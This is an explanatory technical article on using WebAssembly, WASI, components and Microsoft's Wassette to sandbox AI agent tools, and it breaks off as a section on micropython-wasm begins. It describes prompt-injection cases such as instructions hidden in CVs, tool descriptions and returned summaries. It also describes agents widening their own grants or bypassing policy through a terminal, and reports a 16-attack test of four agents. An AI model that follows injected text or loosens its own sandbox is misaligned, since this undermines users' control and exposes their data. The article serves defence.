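# WebAssembly as a sandbox for AI agent tools

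## How WebAssembly isolates a tool from the computer it runs on

WebAssembly is a portable, low-level code format. A compiler translates source code written in C, Rust, Go or another language into WebAssembly instructions, and a program called a runtime checks and executes them. The format began in web browsers, but according to W3C's *Introduction* (2026) to version 3.0 of the core standard, it contains nothing specific to the Web and works equally well elsewhere. The program that runs WebAssembly code is called the host, and the code it runs is called the guest. A guest can access only its own memory and the functions its host supplies, so some developers of AI agents now use WebAssembly as a sandbox, a closed space for software they do not fully trust.

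An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a small server program offers tools to any compatible application. On a personal computer, that server is often an ordinary process running under the user's own account. Even if it is only meant to convert spreadsheets, the operating system will let it read the user's private keys, upload them to a stranger's server and delete the user's photos, because the process has all the user's rights.

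This can go wrong in three ways, and WebAssembly helps with them to different degrees.

The tool itself may be malicious, since people install agent tools from strangers. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, a proposal to tighten the protocol, warns that applications with "one-click" installation can run commands embedded in a tool's configuration before the user has seen them. Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* advises running local servers in a sandbox that permits only what the user has explicitly allowed.

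An agent may also answer a question by writing a short program and running it immediately, with no human reading it first. The program may contain an ordinary mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder, or it may be hostile because someone has steered the model. The computer needs the same protection in both cases, and WebAssembly's *Security* lists protecting users from "buggy or malicious modules" as the first goal of the format's security model.

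The last threat, prompt injection, needs no malicious code. An attacker places text in an agent's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions, and the model then misuses a tool that works as intended. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. SQL injection can be fully prevented because a database engine can keep instructions separate from data, but a language model processes both as one continuous text and predicts the next token. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged component that a less privileged party can trick into acting for them, and sees no prospect of a full fix. The practical advice is to assume that an attacker can use every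 tool the model can use, and to limit those tools with safeguards that do not depend on a model's judgement.

WebAssembly has one safeguard that confines a tool to its own memory and another that confines it to the actions its host has permitted.

### The memory boundary

The basic compiled unit of WebAssembly is the module, a file that declares its imports (what it uses from outside) and its exports (what it makes available to the outside). The runtime validates a module before running any of its code and rejects it if any check fails. It goes through each function one instruction at a time and works out the types of the values that will be on the operand stack, where instructions get their arguments. An instruction that adds two 32-bit integers, for example, passes only if the top two values on the stack will be 32-bit integers. A branch can jump only out of an enclosing block or back to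 the start of an enclosing loop. Every function, table or variable that an instruction refers to by number must exist.

These rules exclude many unsafe operations before the program starts. For example, WebAssembly has no instruction for jumping to an arbitrary address, such as the middle of another function, as native machine code can. WebAssembly's *Type Soundness* defines the formal property, called soundness, to mean that a valid program reads and writes only its own variables, its tables and its linear memory, and never has undefined behaviour. *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* reproduces the core execution rules and the type system in Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs. This formal basis is unusually solid for industrial software, but it concerns the design of the language, and a particular runtime may still implement that design wrongly.

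Linear memory is the resizable block of bytes in which a guest keeps its strings, arrays and buffers. Addresses start at 0, and a C pointer becomes an offset into this block. The runtime doesn't reveal where the block lies in the host's real memory. Because every address the guest uses counts from the start of the block, it could reach outside only with an offset that is too large, so the runtime must catch every access that runs past the end.

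WebAssembly also checks function calls. A direct call identifies its target by number, which validation has already confirmed. C programs also call through function pointers, where the target depends on data that an attacker might have altered. WebAssembly replaces these pointers with positions in a table of function references. At each such call, the runtime checks that the position lies inside the table and that the function there takes and returns the types the caller expects. Version 3.0 of the standard adds a variant that needs no runtime check, because the reference's type already guarantees the match (Rossberg, 2025, *Wasm 3.0*).

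A WebAssembly program cannot access its call stack. A classic way to take over a C program is to overflow a buffer and overwrite the current function's return address. Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, prevents this by storing return addresses in memory that only the runtime can access, according to its *Security* documentation. An overflow can still corrupt some of the program's own variables, because the compiler keeps them on a second stack in linear memory.

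When a guest breaks one of these rules at run time, WebAssembly raises a trap, which stops execution at once. Causes include an address outside linear memory, an indirect call with the wrong signature, a call stack that is too deep, and division by zero. The guest cannot catch a trap and carry on. The host receives the error and can continue with its other work.

A trap does not undo what the guest has already done, so a file the guest deleted stays deleted. An endless loop does not cause a trap, so a host that wants a time limit has to impose one. A trap can also leave the guest's own data half updated. Components, a packaged form of module, therefore lock after a trap, and the host has to start a fresh copy. A Wasmtime user ran into this lock when a second call failed with "cannot enter component instance". bjorn3 (2025) explained that it prevents anyone from continuing to run the component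 with corrupt data.

### A read at address 70,000

For example, a guest might have one page of linear memory. A WebAssembly page is 65,536 bytes, so the valid addresses run from 0 to 65,535. One of the guest's load instructions tries to read a four-byte integer at address 70,000.

A load has an address *a*, which the program computes as it runs, and a fixed offset *o*, which the compiler has written into the instruction. If the load reads *n* bytes and the memory is *M* bytes long, the rule is that the guest traps whenever

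*a* + *o* + *n* > *M*.

Here the sum is 70,000 + 0 + 4 = 70,004, which exceeds 65,536, so the guest traps. A four-byte read that starts inside memory, at 65,534, also traps because its last two bytes would be past the end.

The sum of the address and the offset must not wrap around. In plain 32-bit arithmetic, an address of 4,294,967,295 plus an offset of 70 comes out as 69, which would look valid. The standard prevents this by giving the sum a 33rd bit, so it keeps its true value and fails the bounds check.

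A runtime can enforce the rule by compiling a comparison before every load and store. This is slow because programs access memory constantly, so many runtimes have the processor catch bad accesses instead. The runtime reserves a stretch of the host's virtual addresses far larger than the guest's memory and makes only the first 65,536 bytes accessible, leaving the rest as a guard region. The compiled code then adds 70,000 to the block's starting address and reads from there without a comparison. Because that location is inaccessible, the processor raises a fault, the operating system passes it to a handler, and the handler turns it into a trap. In a 2016 design document for V8, the engine in Google's Chrome, the handler first checks whether the fault came from an out-of-bounds access in WebAssembly, because a fault anywhere else is a bug in the host.

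The reservation must be about 8 GiB, because the address and the offset are each at most 2³² − 1, so their sum is at most 2³³ − 2. *Fast WebAssembly memory* (Grunert, 2023) describes such a layout in WebKit, the engine behind Safari, with up to 4 GB of usable memory inside an 8 GB reservation. In this layout, any address that a 32-bit guest can express falls either in its own memory or in the guard region.

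The trick adds no overhead to each memory access, but it is safe only if the memory layout is right. While bringing WebAssembly to WebKit on Windows, Grunert found that a request to make the guard pages inaccessible freed them instead. An out-of-bounds read soon after start-up still faulted because nothing occupied those addresses yet, so the bug looked like correct behaviour most of the time. But once the host had reused the freed addresses, a read at 70,000 could have returned whatever was stored there.

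Wasmtime's developers plan for compiler bugs. By default, their runtime relies on page faults to catch out-of-bounds accesses, and it places an additional 2 GiB guard region before the memory, where no correct program could reach. This region protects against a compiler bug that treats an unsigned 32-bit offset as a signed one. The lowest signed 32-bit value is −2³¹, which is exactly 2 GiB before the start of the memory, so the faulty access would land in the guard region and do no harm.

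This method doesn't work for the 64-bit memories in version 3.0, which raise the limit from 4 gigabytes to a theoretical 16 exabytes, as Rossberg notes. No current processor has enough addresses to surround such a memory with guard pages, so a runtime has to go back to comparing each address with the memory's size.

Address 70,000 becomes valid if the guest requests a second page and the runtime grants it. The memory is then 131,072 bytes long, and the same read succeeds. A module can declare a maximum size for its memory.

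The sandbox puts a boundary around a tool's whole block of memory, but there are no comparable boundaries inside it. If a tool written in C copies too much text into a buffer at address 60,000, it overwrites whatever comes next, and the runtime doesn't stop it because the writes are valid. WebAssembly acknowledges that an attacker can also redirect an indirect call to another function with the same signature. A hostile PDF can therefore still exploit a memory bug in a PDF reader, but the sandbox limits the attacker to controlling the reader and doing whatever the host lets it do. Version 3.0 lets a module declare several memories, and Rossberg suggests using one of them to keep private data separate, though a compiler or programmer has to choose to do so.

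Guest code may also infer secrets without any forbidden read, because it runs as machine code on shared hardware. It may use timing, or traces that the processor leaves when it guesses ahead, as in the Spectre family of attacks. W3C leaves defence against these attacks to hosts. Wasmtime has a few protections, including one for table lookups, and its developers describe the problem as a subject of ongoing research.

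### The authority boundary

A module with no imports can only compute. It can sort a list or parse a document that the host has put into its memory, and return an answer. It cannot open a file, read the clock or send a packet, because WebAssembly has no instructions for these. To access anything outside, the module must import and call a function that the host supplies, called a host function.

For some agent tools this is already enough. A spreadsheet converter could take the bytes of one file and return the bytes of another. Most useful tools need more, and until 2019 each host had to invent its own functions to provide it. In March 2019, Mozilla's *Standardizing WASI* announced a common set, the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), with portability and security as its stated principles. WASI now includes standard functions for files, network connections, clocks, random numbers and other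 host services. A subgroup of the W3C's WebAssembly Community Group develops it, according to WASI.dev's *Introduction*.

WASI differs from an ordinary operating system mainly in where permissions come from. On Linux or Windows, a process inherits the permissions of the user who started it, which security engineers call ambient authority. It can reach any file or network address that the user can, as well as the user's environment variables, where many programs keep their passwords. Under WASI, a guest starts with no permissions, and the host adds them one at a time. Each permission, such as access to one folder or one network address, is a grant.

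In the first version of WASI, the host gives a guest access to files by opening a folder before the guest starts and entering it in a table that the runtime keeps for that guest. The guest receives only the folder's position in the table, say 3. To read a file, it calls a host function with that number and a path inside the folder. The runtime looks up entry 3, finds the folder and reads the file. The guest can make up another number, such as 9, but according to the documentation for an early release of Wasmtime, this doesn't give it any new resource. The permissions are stored in the table, which the guest cannot write to.

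For the spreadsheet converter, a host could grant read access to one folder, write access to another, and no network access. The converter then can't reach the private keys, because no entry in the table leads to them. This protection doesn't depend on a program applying a rule to every file on the disk.

WASI.dev's *Security* says these limits hold whatever the host process itself may do, so an agent running with all its user's rights can still run a tool with almost none. It also says this makes the sandbox stronger than typical isolation between operating-system processes. That conclusion seems hasty, because in a typical runtime the guest's compiled code runs inside the host's own process, and a serious flaw in the runtime may let the guest do everything that process can do. A restricted operating-system process has the kernel as an independent barrier. WASI starts from a much better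 default, but that doesn't make its isolation stronger.

### Components: several guests that share no memory

An agent usually has several tools, and a tool usually contains code from more than one author. Core modules can't directly exchange anything more complex than numbers, because their functions take and return only a few basic types, mainly integers and floating-point numbers. To pass a string, one module passes an address and a length, and the other reads the bytes from a memory that both can access. Each module can then also read, and perhaps overwrite, everything else in that memory.

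The component model is a second specification, layered on top of the core one, that removes the need to share. A component wraps one or more modules in a typed interface. The author writes the interface in a language called WIT (WebAssembly Interface Type), and a search tool might declare

`search: func(query: string) -> list<string>`

with no mention of addresses or lengths. A component may not export its memory, as Bytecode Alliance's *Why the Component Model?* specifies, and Bytecode Alliance's *Components* adds that it may not import one either. (The Bytecode Alliance is the organisation behind Wasmtime.) Two components can affect each other only through the functions in their interfaces.

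Strings pass between components according to the canonical ABI (application binary interface), which defines how each WIT type is represented in bytes. Bytecode Alliance's *Canonical ABI* explains that components need a shared format because a C program and a Rust program may store strings quite differently. The search tool builds the list it returns in its own memory. The runtime then reserves space for each string in the calling component's memory by calling an allocation function that every component must provide. It copies the bytes there and gives the caller their new address, so neither component ever holds an address in the other's memory.

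It makes little sense to copy open files and data streams across a component's boundary, so a component refers to them by number. Each number is a position in a table that belongs to that component alone, so inventing a number can't give the component access to anything outside its table. WASI protects folders in the same way. When a component passes on the readable end of a stream, it loses access to that end.

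In a discussion among Wasmtime developers, Hickey (2024) described communication between components as meant for parties that distrust each other and "not zero cost", since a reference is quick to pass but a list of bytes must be copied. The time spent copying hardly matters for most agent tools, because a model takes far longer to write its request than any runtime takes to copy the answer. It could be noticeable for a tool that moves large images or datasets.

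Developers can join components by connecting one component's imports to another's exports, and can build a whole application from small isolated parts this way. For instance, a developer could restrict a tool's web access without changing the tool's code. The tool would get the same web interface from a second component instead of directly from the host, and that component would forward only requests bound for an approved address.

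The connections between components can also be inspected before anything runs. For example, the Bytecode Alliance describes checking that a component with business logic has no path to a component with personal data. This kind of check is strong when it finds no path. If there is a path, the types show much less about what data might pass along it, because a function that accepts a string will accept a password as well as a search term.

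### From WASI 0.1 to 0.3

WASI has had three milestone releases, and the way a guest receives its grants has changed with each.

WASI 0.1 works with plain modules and follows the style of POSIX, the traditional function set of Unix systems. The host grants access only through the command or configuration that starts the guest. The module file shows which functions it imports, such as the one for reading files, but that function can't read any files until the host supplies a folder. The module file alone therefore doesn't show what the tool will be able to reach.

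WASI 0.2, which the WASI Subgroup approved on 24 January 2024, rebuilt the system on components. WASI.dev's *WASI P2* describes the move to WIT, in which files, sockets, clocks and random numbers are separate interfaces. This is the most valuable change for an agent's user, because a component that does not import the network interface cannot open a connection, and anyone can check the file for that import before running it. An import shows only the kind of access, and the host decides which folders or addresses the component can reach.

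WASI 0.3 followed on 11 June 2026, after the subgroup voted to ratify it. Most of the release concerns asynchronous operations, which let a program do other work while it waits for a disk or a network. The release affects isolation in two ways.

In WASI 0.2, a guest needed a special network handle and had to pass it into each operation that opened a connection. According to WASI.dev's *WASI 0.3*, that handle has been removed, and the host now grants network access to the component as a whole. The component's outer boundary is unchanged, but inside it there is no longer even a formal distinction between code that holds the handle and code that doesn't. A developer who wants to keep one library off the network should put it in its own component.

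The other makes that advice practical. In WASI 0.2, each component ran its own loop to wait for events, and the loops had no way to coordinate. Bytecode Alliance's *Native Async with WASI 0.3* gives the example of one component waiting for a second, which in turn waits for the host. The second component had to keep running just to signal to the first that data had arrived. This gave developers a reason not to divide a program into isolated parts. In 0.3, the host runs a single event loop for all components, and streams pass from one component to the next with clear ownership.

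This has a drawback that gets little attention in the announcements. The scheduling code is now part of the runtime, which every guest depends on. In its ratification announcement, the Bytecode Alliance also recommends that services that used to communicate over a network run as components in one process, and it expects calls between them to take nanoseconds instead of milliseconds. Those services may previously have run on separate machines, or at least in separate processes, but once they share a process, only the runtime isolates them from each other.

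The core of WebAssembly is a finished specification that browsers implement. WASI is less settled. WASI.dev's *Releases* lists 0.3 as stable and current, 0.2 as superseded and 0.1 as legacy, but most compilers and language tools still target 0.2, and 0.1 is still widely used in production. Wasmtime runs 0.3 components by default from version 46. In August 2026 the subgroup adopted two more features of the component model for version 0.3.1, neither of which changes what a guest can access. All the WASI interfaces are formally still proposals. Files, sockets, clocks, random numbers, command-line functions and web requests are at phase 3 of a five-phase process whose last two phases nobody has yet defined. WASI-NN, through which a guest asks the host to run a neural network, is at phase 2.

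WASI 1.0 is some way off. Under the Bytecode Alliance's 2026 plan, it must wait for version 1.0 of the component model, which requires two browser engines to implement the model. Mozilla and Google's V8 team have shown interest but have not committed. One change planned on the way to 1.0 would improve isolation by moving the complex code that converts strings between formats from the runtime into the guest, where a mistake would endanger only that guest.

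### What the guarantee depends on

A WebAssembly guest can do no harm to an agent's user beyond what its grants allow if the runtime compiles and executes it as the standard prescribes, every host function does exactly what it should, and the grants cover no more than the task needs. The runtime and the host functions make up the trusted base, all of which must be correct for isolation to hold. If part of it fails, the guest may be able to read, write or run something outside its linear memory and its grants, which is called a sandbox escape.

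The first condition depends mainly on the compiler. Validation checks the WebAssembly instructions, but the processor runs the machine code compiled from them. If the compiler miscalculates one address, a valid program can end up reading the host's memory. Wasmtime's developers write the runtime in Rust, which prevents many memory errors in the runtime's own code, and they have it erase a guest's memory after use where possible. But Rust does not ensure that the compiler produces correct machine code, and flaws of this kind turned up in 2026.

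Host functions are a less obvious weak point. The function that opens files runs with the host's full rights and has to check that a path stays inside the granted folder. Abbadini, Beretta and colleagues (2023) highlight that runtimes perform these security checks in their own wrapper code, where one bug can defeat the restriction, and propose separating the access rules from the wrappers. Printing also carries a risk, because a terminal treats certain character sequences as commands. Wasmtime's developers warn that, depending on the terminal, text from a guest could write files or execute commands, so they made the runtime replace such sequences with harmless text whenever the output goes to a terminal. Someone who adds a custom host function for an agent has to anticipate such problems on their own, and W3C states that the host is responsible for the choice of functions and the policy behind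 them.

Of the three conditions, only the grants can't be set by a runtime developer for everyone, because the right grants depend on the task. They also provide nearly all the protection against prompt injection. The memory boundary stops a malicious converter from reaching anything outside the sandbox, but it doesn't stop a non-malicious mail tool from leaking messages when the model calling it has been misled by prompt injection. If the tool's grants allow it to read the messages and send them to the attacker's address, the messages leak even though the sandbox works as specified. The host can guard against this by refusing the tool one of those two permissions or by limiting the addresses to a short list.

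## Wassette: third-party agent tools packaged as components

A host has to decide which permissions to grant each tool it runs, and the decision is hardest when a stranger wrote the tool and an agent installs it partway through a task. Microsoft released Wassette, an open-source MCP server, for this case in August 2025. Its only built-in tools are a dozen for managing other tools. Wassette loads WebAssembly components, offers their functions to the agent as tools, and runs them in Wasmtime with the permissions listed in a policy file. In the launch post, Yosh Wuyts describes "supply runs" in which an agent notices that it lacks a tool, finds one and installs it, with the user stepping in only at key moments.

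### From the registry to a running tool

Wuyts demonstrates this with a component called fetch, which downloads web pages. It is in an OCI registry, the kind of online store developers use for container images. The user asks GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, to load the component from its registry address. Copilot shows the address and waits for the user to press "Continue". Wassette then downloads the file, and Wasmtime compiles it.

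The agent still has to learn how to call the tool. Wassette reads the component's WIT interface, which for a tool like this comes down to one line:

`fetch: func(url: string) -> result<string, string>`

Wassette converts this line to JSON Schema, a standard way to describe the structure of JSON data. The schema requires an input object with a text field named `url`. The output contains either `ok` with the page's text or `err` with an error message. According to Microsoft's *Core Concepts*, every function that a component exports becomes a separate MCP tool, so an author writes ordinary functions without dealing with MCP. However, developers have to rewrite their existing MCP servers, which Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* describes as the biggest barrier to adoption.

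A schema gives a tool's types but not its purpose. Microsoft's *Documenting WIT Interfaces* explains that a component's developer can describe the purpose in documentation embedded in the component, which Wassette turns into the description the agent sees. The developer can therefore put text in front of the model before any of the component's code runs, and the sandbox does not restrict what instructions that text contains.

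When the model calls the tool, Wassette checks the arguments against the declared types and builds a WASI environment from the component's policy. It starts a fresh instance with its own linear memory, calls the function and converts the result back to JSON. Memory contents are lost between calls, but any files the tool has written remain.

In the demonstration, fetch could not reach any address at first. Copilot asked the user to let it contact opensource.microsoft.com, the user agreed, and Copilot fetched a blog post from there and summarised it.

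### The policy file and who can change it

A newly loaded component has no access to files, the network or environment variables. Its policy file, a short text file that Wassette keeps next to the component, lists whatever the user has added. A tool that reads one folder of notes and synchronises them with one server might have this policy:

```
permissions:
  storage:
    allow:
      - uri: "fs:///home/user/notes/**"
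        access: ["read"]
  network:
    allow:
      - host: "sync.example.com"
```

Wassette refuses everything that is not on the list. The component receives an ordinary error, and the attempt goes into the log.

How much this protects depends on how narrow the entries are. Microsoft's *Managing Permissions* gives an example of a policy to avoid, in which one line opens the whole disk for reading and writing. The claim in Microsoft's *MCP Threat Model* (2025) that it is "impossible to accidentally grant excessive permissions" is therefore too strong. *Managing Permissions* also lists addresses that tools commonly need, including `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.blob.core.windows.net`, though it advises granting only those a component requires. Anyone can rent storage under those two names, so a tool with either grant could send data to a stranger's account without contacting a forbidden address.

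Users can change a policy by editing the file, typing a command, or asking the agent in plain language, the method Microsoft recommends. Wassette gives the agent tools such as `grant-network-permission`, which takes a component's ID and an address and grants the component access to that address. Microsoft's *Built-in Tools* lists no parameter that shows whether a person agreed to the grant.

An agent that can call the grant tools can change the policy that the runtime enforces. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's threat model, which treats the agent as untrusted and places enforcement in the runtime, "where the agent cannot interfere". The runtime does check each file access against the policy, whatever the model has written. But a prompt injection could make the agent widen a tool's grants and then use the tool, and the runtime would allow whatever the new policy permits.

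In the demonstration, Copilot's confirmation dialog prevents this. But the dialog is part of the client application, and other clients may handle permission requests differently. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier decides most permission prompts instead of the user. A permission granted that way depends on a model's judgement, which the sandbox was supposed to make unnecessary.

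An agent that can only request a grant is safer, but the request arrives in the middle of a task that the user wants finished. Wuyts mentions that agents sometimes need a nudge such as "please fix the permission errors", which doesn't approve any particular address. A malicious component could try to contact an address its author chose, fail, and leave the agent to conclude that allowing the address would fix the error. The user's protection would then depend on the next dialog showing the address clearly and on the user reading it.

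Wassette's *Changelog* (2026) lists a startup flag, added in version 0.3.4 in November 2025, that removes all the built-in tools. The operator then loads components and sets their grants in advance, and the agent can use only those components. This is a sensible setting for untrusted tools, though it means the agent can't fetch new components itself.

Many coding agents have a terminal, and if it runs under the user's account, they can also use it to run Wassette's grant command or edit the policy file. The developers supply an instruction file that tells agents to use the grant tools instead of editing policies by hand, but a model can ignore it. To enforce the policy on the agent, an operator has to keep the policy where the agent's account cannot write, for instance by running Wassette in a container or under a different user.

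### A notes tool with one folder and one address

Suppose that the policy above is in force, the agent cannot change it, and the notes tool turns out to be hostile.

The tool first tries to read the user's private key, which is outside the notes folder. Wassette blocks the read regardless of how the model phrased the call, because the runtime has given the tool access only to the notes folder.

Next the tool tries to contact `collector.example.net`. Wassette blocks this too, because the policy names only `sync.example.com`. A list of names cannot by itself stop an attacker from redirecting requests by corrupting DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, because a redirected request to `sync.example.com` still matches the list. Microsoft says domain-specific grants prevent this attack, but the protection would have to come from an encrypted connection that checks the server's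 certificate.

The tool then reads every note in the folder and sends them all to `sync.example.com`. Wassette permits this because the policy allows both steps. If the tool's author runs that server, the author now has the notes. If it is a shared service where anyone can open an account, even a harmless tool could leak the notes, because text hidden in one of them might cause the model to synchronise with an attacker's account. Microsoft correctly argues that a component cannot leak data without network access to the attacker's infrastructure, but the attacker may own, or have an account on, a server that the user has already approved.

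Finally, the model calls the notes tool for a summary, and the tool returns one with an added instruction to forward the user's latest invoices to a new address. Wassette permits this as well, because the tool has returned a string, as its interface specifies. The notes tool has no access to mail and doesn't need any, because the model can call the mail tool, which runs with its own grants.

Microsoft acknowledges in the threat model that whoever manipulates the agent gains the combined permissions of all its tools. A policy that restricts each component separately is therefore weaker than it looks. For example, if one tool can read files but not access the network, and another can access the network but not read files, an agent with both tools lets the language model carry text from one to the other.

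A stricter runtime would not solve the last two cases. Stealing the notes and making a backup that the user wanted both involve reads in an allowed folder and a request to an allowed address. They differ in who controls the receiving account and what the user intended, and neither fact appears in the guest's memory or the policy file. The runtime copies the misleading summary as a series of bytes, but whether a sentence in it is a lie or an instruction depends on what it means to the reader.

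Data-flow rules can help with some of this. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) recommends labelling data with its origin, tracking where it goes, and checking tool calls against a policy outside the model. A host could label everything the notes tool returns as untrusted, and refuse to let untrusted text trigger an email unless the user confirms it. The host would then stop the forged request about the invoices at the mail tool.

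Once untrusted text enters a language model's context, the host cannot easily determine which of the model's later words it influenced. A cautious host treats everything the model writes from then on as untrusted, so nearly every call soon needs confirmation. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a separate context that holds only the data it needs. None of the four agents they studied does this.

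A data-flow rule cannot forbid notes from going to the synchronisation server either, since the tool is meant to send them there. Splitting the tool in two would be better. One component would read and encrypt the notes without any network access, and the host would pass the result directly to a second component that can reach the server but not the folder or the encryption key. The server would then receive only encrypted notes. A flaw or a deliberate trick in the encrypting component could still expose the notes, but a user would have much less code to worry about.

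Human approval adds knowledge that the runtime's rules lack, such as whether the user asked for a backup and whether the account is hers. She can use that knowledge only if the question is specific, such as "Send 214 notes to this account?" rather than "Allow the notes tool?" Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue and of users who grant too much, both familiar from phone apps, and advise tying permissions to behaviour that users can observe. Approval is better suited to the theft than to the misleading summary, because a user can quickly recognise a wrong destination but may never look at the text that a tool returned to the model.

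### What digests and signatures prove

A policy limits what a component can access, but it doesn't establish where the component came from or whether it has changed since someone reviewed it. The component model doesn't establish this either, because publishing and distribution are outside its core, according to the Bytecode Alliance's *Distributing and Fetching Components and WIT*.

A digest is a short string computed from a file's contents, usually with the SHA-256 function. Changing a single byte gives a different digest, so a user who has reviewed a component and recorded its digest can check later that she is getting the same file. A registry tag such as `latest` doesn't provide this assurance, because the publisher can attach it to a different file at any time. Obelisk's *Publishing the WASM Component*, the documentation of another system that runs components, suggests adding the digest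 partly for this reason.

Microsoft's examples mostly load components by the `latest` tag, so someone who follows them could review a harmless notes tool and later load a changed version from the same address. Wassette also names each policy file after the component's ID rather than its digest, so the permissions in the file are not tied to the version the user reviewed.

*Securely Signing WebAssembly Components with Cosign (OIDC)* (Randall, 2025) shows how to sign a component with a program called Cosign. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, so they have no long-lived signing key to protect, and the recipient verifies the signature before running the component. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular identity signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

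A signature does not show that the code is harmless or that the identity's owner still controls the account. Microsoft acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a developer's account can publish malicious components with valid signatures. A signature also would not change any of the four outcomes for the notes tool. A signed tool can still send the whole folder to its author. The user does learn whom she is trusting, which helps if she has some reason to trust that publisher.

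It is unclear how much of this Wassette itself checks. Microsoft's documentation lists cryptographic signature verification among the architecture's goals, but the loading sequence it describes goes from download to compilation with no signature check. Signatures and checksums for policy files are listed as future work. They matter because the design lets an operator attach a policy from a web address, and someone who tampered with that file could loosen the sandbox's restrictions without changing the component.

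Microsoft also ranks sources by trust, with local files first, then registries, then ordinary web addresses. Ranking local files highest makes sense for a file that the user compiled, but much less for one that an agent downloaded a minute earlier. Wassette's searchable list of components offers little extra assurance, because the automatic check on new entries described in the changelog tests whether Wassette can load them. This filters out broken links but not malicious tools.

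### Packaging a whole server with wasmcp

Wassette is an ordinary program that runs components, whereas wasmcp builds the MCP server itself as a component. In *Build MCP Servers with Wasmcp and Spin*, McDonald (2025) combines a tool written in Rust with one written in Python and adds ready-made components that handle the protocol. The result is a single file that runs in Spin (a framework for WebAssembly applications), in Wasmtime or on other compatible platforms.

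In McDonald's example, the grants come from a Spin configuration file. Its `allowed_outbound_hosts` list is initially empty, and the developer fills it in before the server starts. The agent has no tool for changing the list, which avoids the main weakness of Wassette's default setup.

The grants are coarser, though, because the list applies to the finished server. An address added for the Python tool is, by default, also open to the Rust tool. The tools still share no memory, but calls pass through them in a chain. In the published code, each tool component checks the name of the requested tool and returns nothing if the tool is not its own, and the call then moves to the next component. A malicious component early in the chain could read the arguments of calls meant for another tool, or answer those calls itself. wasmcp therefore seems better suited to a developer combining tools she trusts,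 and Wassette to a user who wants to keep strangers' tools apart.

### Effects that bypass the check

Before demonstrating the fetch component, Wuyts switches off Copilot's built-in fetch and browser tools so that Copilot will use the new component. Had he left them on, Copilot could have downloaded the page through its own tools, bypassing Wassette's list of permitted addresses.

Operating-system designers call the missing property complete mediation, which means that every action that has an outside effect must pass through the check. A sandbox around one tool provides it for that tool at best. It doesn't cover the agent's own terminal, its built-in browser or another MCP server the user installed.

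An agent can use a WebAssembly sandbox and still run many of its tools outside it. One example is IronClaw, a security-focused agent written in Rust and modelled on OpenClaw, a popular personal agent with access to its user's files, accounts and shell. Pirch and colleagues report that IronClaw runs tools in a WebAssembly sandbox if the agent calls them directly, but not if it reaches them through an MCP server. A sandboxed tool can access only the workspace folder and a list of permitted web addresses. An MCP server normally runs in a separate process that the agent's WebAssembly runtime does not control.

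The same tool may run with a few grants or with all the user's rights, depending on how the agent connects to it. Wassette addresses this for local tools by putting the sandbox inside the MCP server, but only for tools that someone has compiled to components. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a program that audits MCP tools and handles the same limit with two modes. One runs portable tools under WASI with selected grants, and the other runs unmodified native servers. The native mode lacks WASI's containment, so the paper advises adding an operating-system sandbox such as Docker.

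Pirch and colleagues also tested what these gaps mean in practice by trying 16 attacks on each of four agents. They restored a clean virtual machine before every test and monitored file and network activity from the operating system's kernel, so they did not have to rely on the agent's reports of what had happened. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, which does not use a sandbox by default. Against IronClaw, seven succeeded, five failed, and the other four targeted features it lacked. IronClaw blocked attempts to overwrite the agent's own code or collect stored credentials, but attackers could still read other users' data, send messages to outsiders and change the configuration. An attack that fetched an arbitrary web address also worked, despite the list of permitted addresses for sandboxed tools. Pirch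 and colleagues point out that an attacker who finds one channel restricted can choose another, so network rules have to cover every channel.

WebAssembly can't be credited with the whole improvement over OpenClaw. Nanobot, a small Python agent tested with its Linux sandbox on, also fell to seven attacks, and it blocked all five in the sandboxing group, while IronClaw blocked four. NemoClaw, which runs the entire agent in a container, was the only one to stop the arbitrary web request, as complete mediation of the network should. But 11 attacks succeeded against it, including several between users of the same agent, which a container around the whole agent does not help prevent. These results are for default or recommended settings in one month of 2026, and a careful administrator could do better.

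### Whether Wassette is ready for production

Microsoft's own pages differ on whether Wassette is ready for production. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* answers that question by describing Wassette as "actively developed and used by Microsoft", and advises users to test it and review its security for their own purposes. According to the project's README, as copied by GitPedia's *Wassette* (2026) on 20 June 2026, Wassette is "not production ready yet" and may change significantly. The README deserves more weight because it answers the question directly, while the FAQ doesn't explicitly say Wassette is ready.

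The latest release in that copy was version 0.4.0, from 4 February 2026. Wassette's changelog shows active development until then, and this release added detailed logs of tool calls and clearer messages about refused network requests. The record on security maintenance is mixed. In October 2025 the developers turned off an automated security audit to reduce noise in their build system, but the next month's release fixed two published flaws in libraries that Wassette uses, one of them in Wasmtime.

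Wassette 0.4.0 bundles Wasmtime 38.0.4, and Wasmtime has since reached at least version 46. Wasmtime's developers fixed serious flaws during 2026, but Wassette users get those fixes only when somebody updates the bundled runtime.

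## Running code that a model wrote: micropython-wasm and ToolPro

Wassette runs tools that somebody wrote, compiled and published in advance. When an agent writes a program and runs it immediately, there is no publisher to trust and no time for a person to read the code. The host must therefore set limits beforehand on what any such program can access and how long it can run.

Datasette is an open-source program for exploring databases. Its plugins run with all the application's rights, and its assistant, Datasette Agent, needs to run Python that a model has just written. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, Willison (2026), who develops Datasette, presents micropython-wasm, an experimental package for running such code inside Wasmtime.

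### A whole interpreter as the guest

A compiler can translate a Rust program entirely into WebAssembly before it runs. Python is harder because a program can build a string while it runs and pass it to `eval()`, which executes the string as code, so something must be able to process Python code at runtime. The guest in micropython-wasm is therefore a complete Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, which reads the model's program as text.

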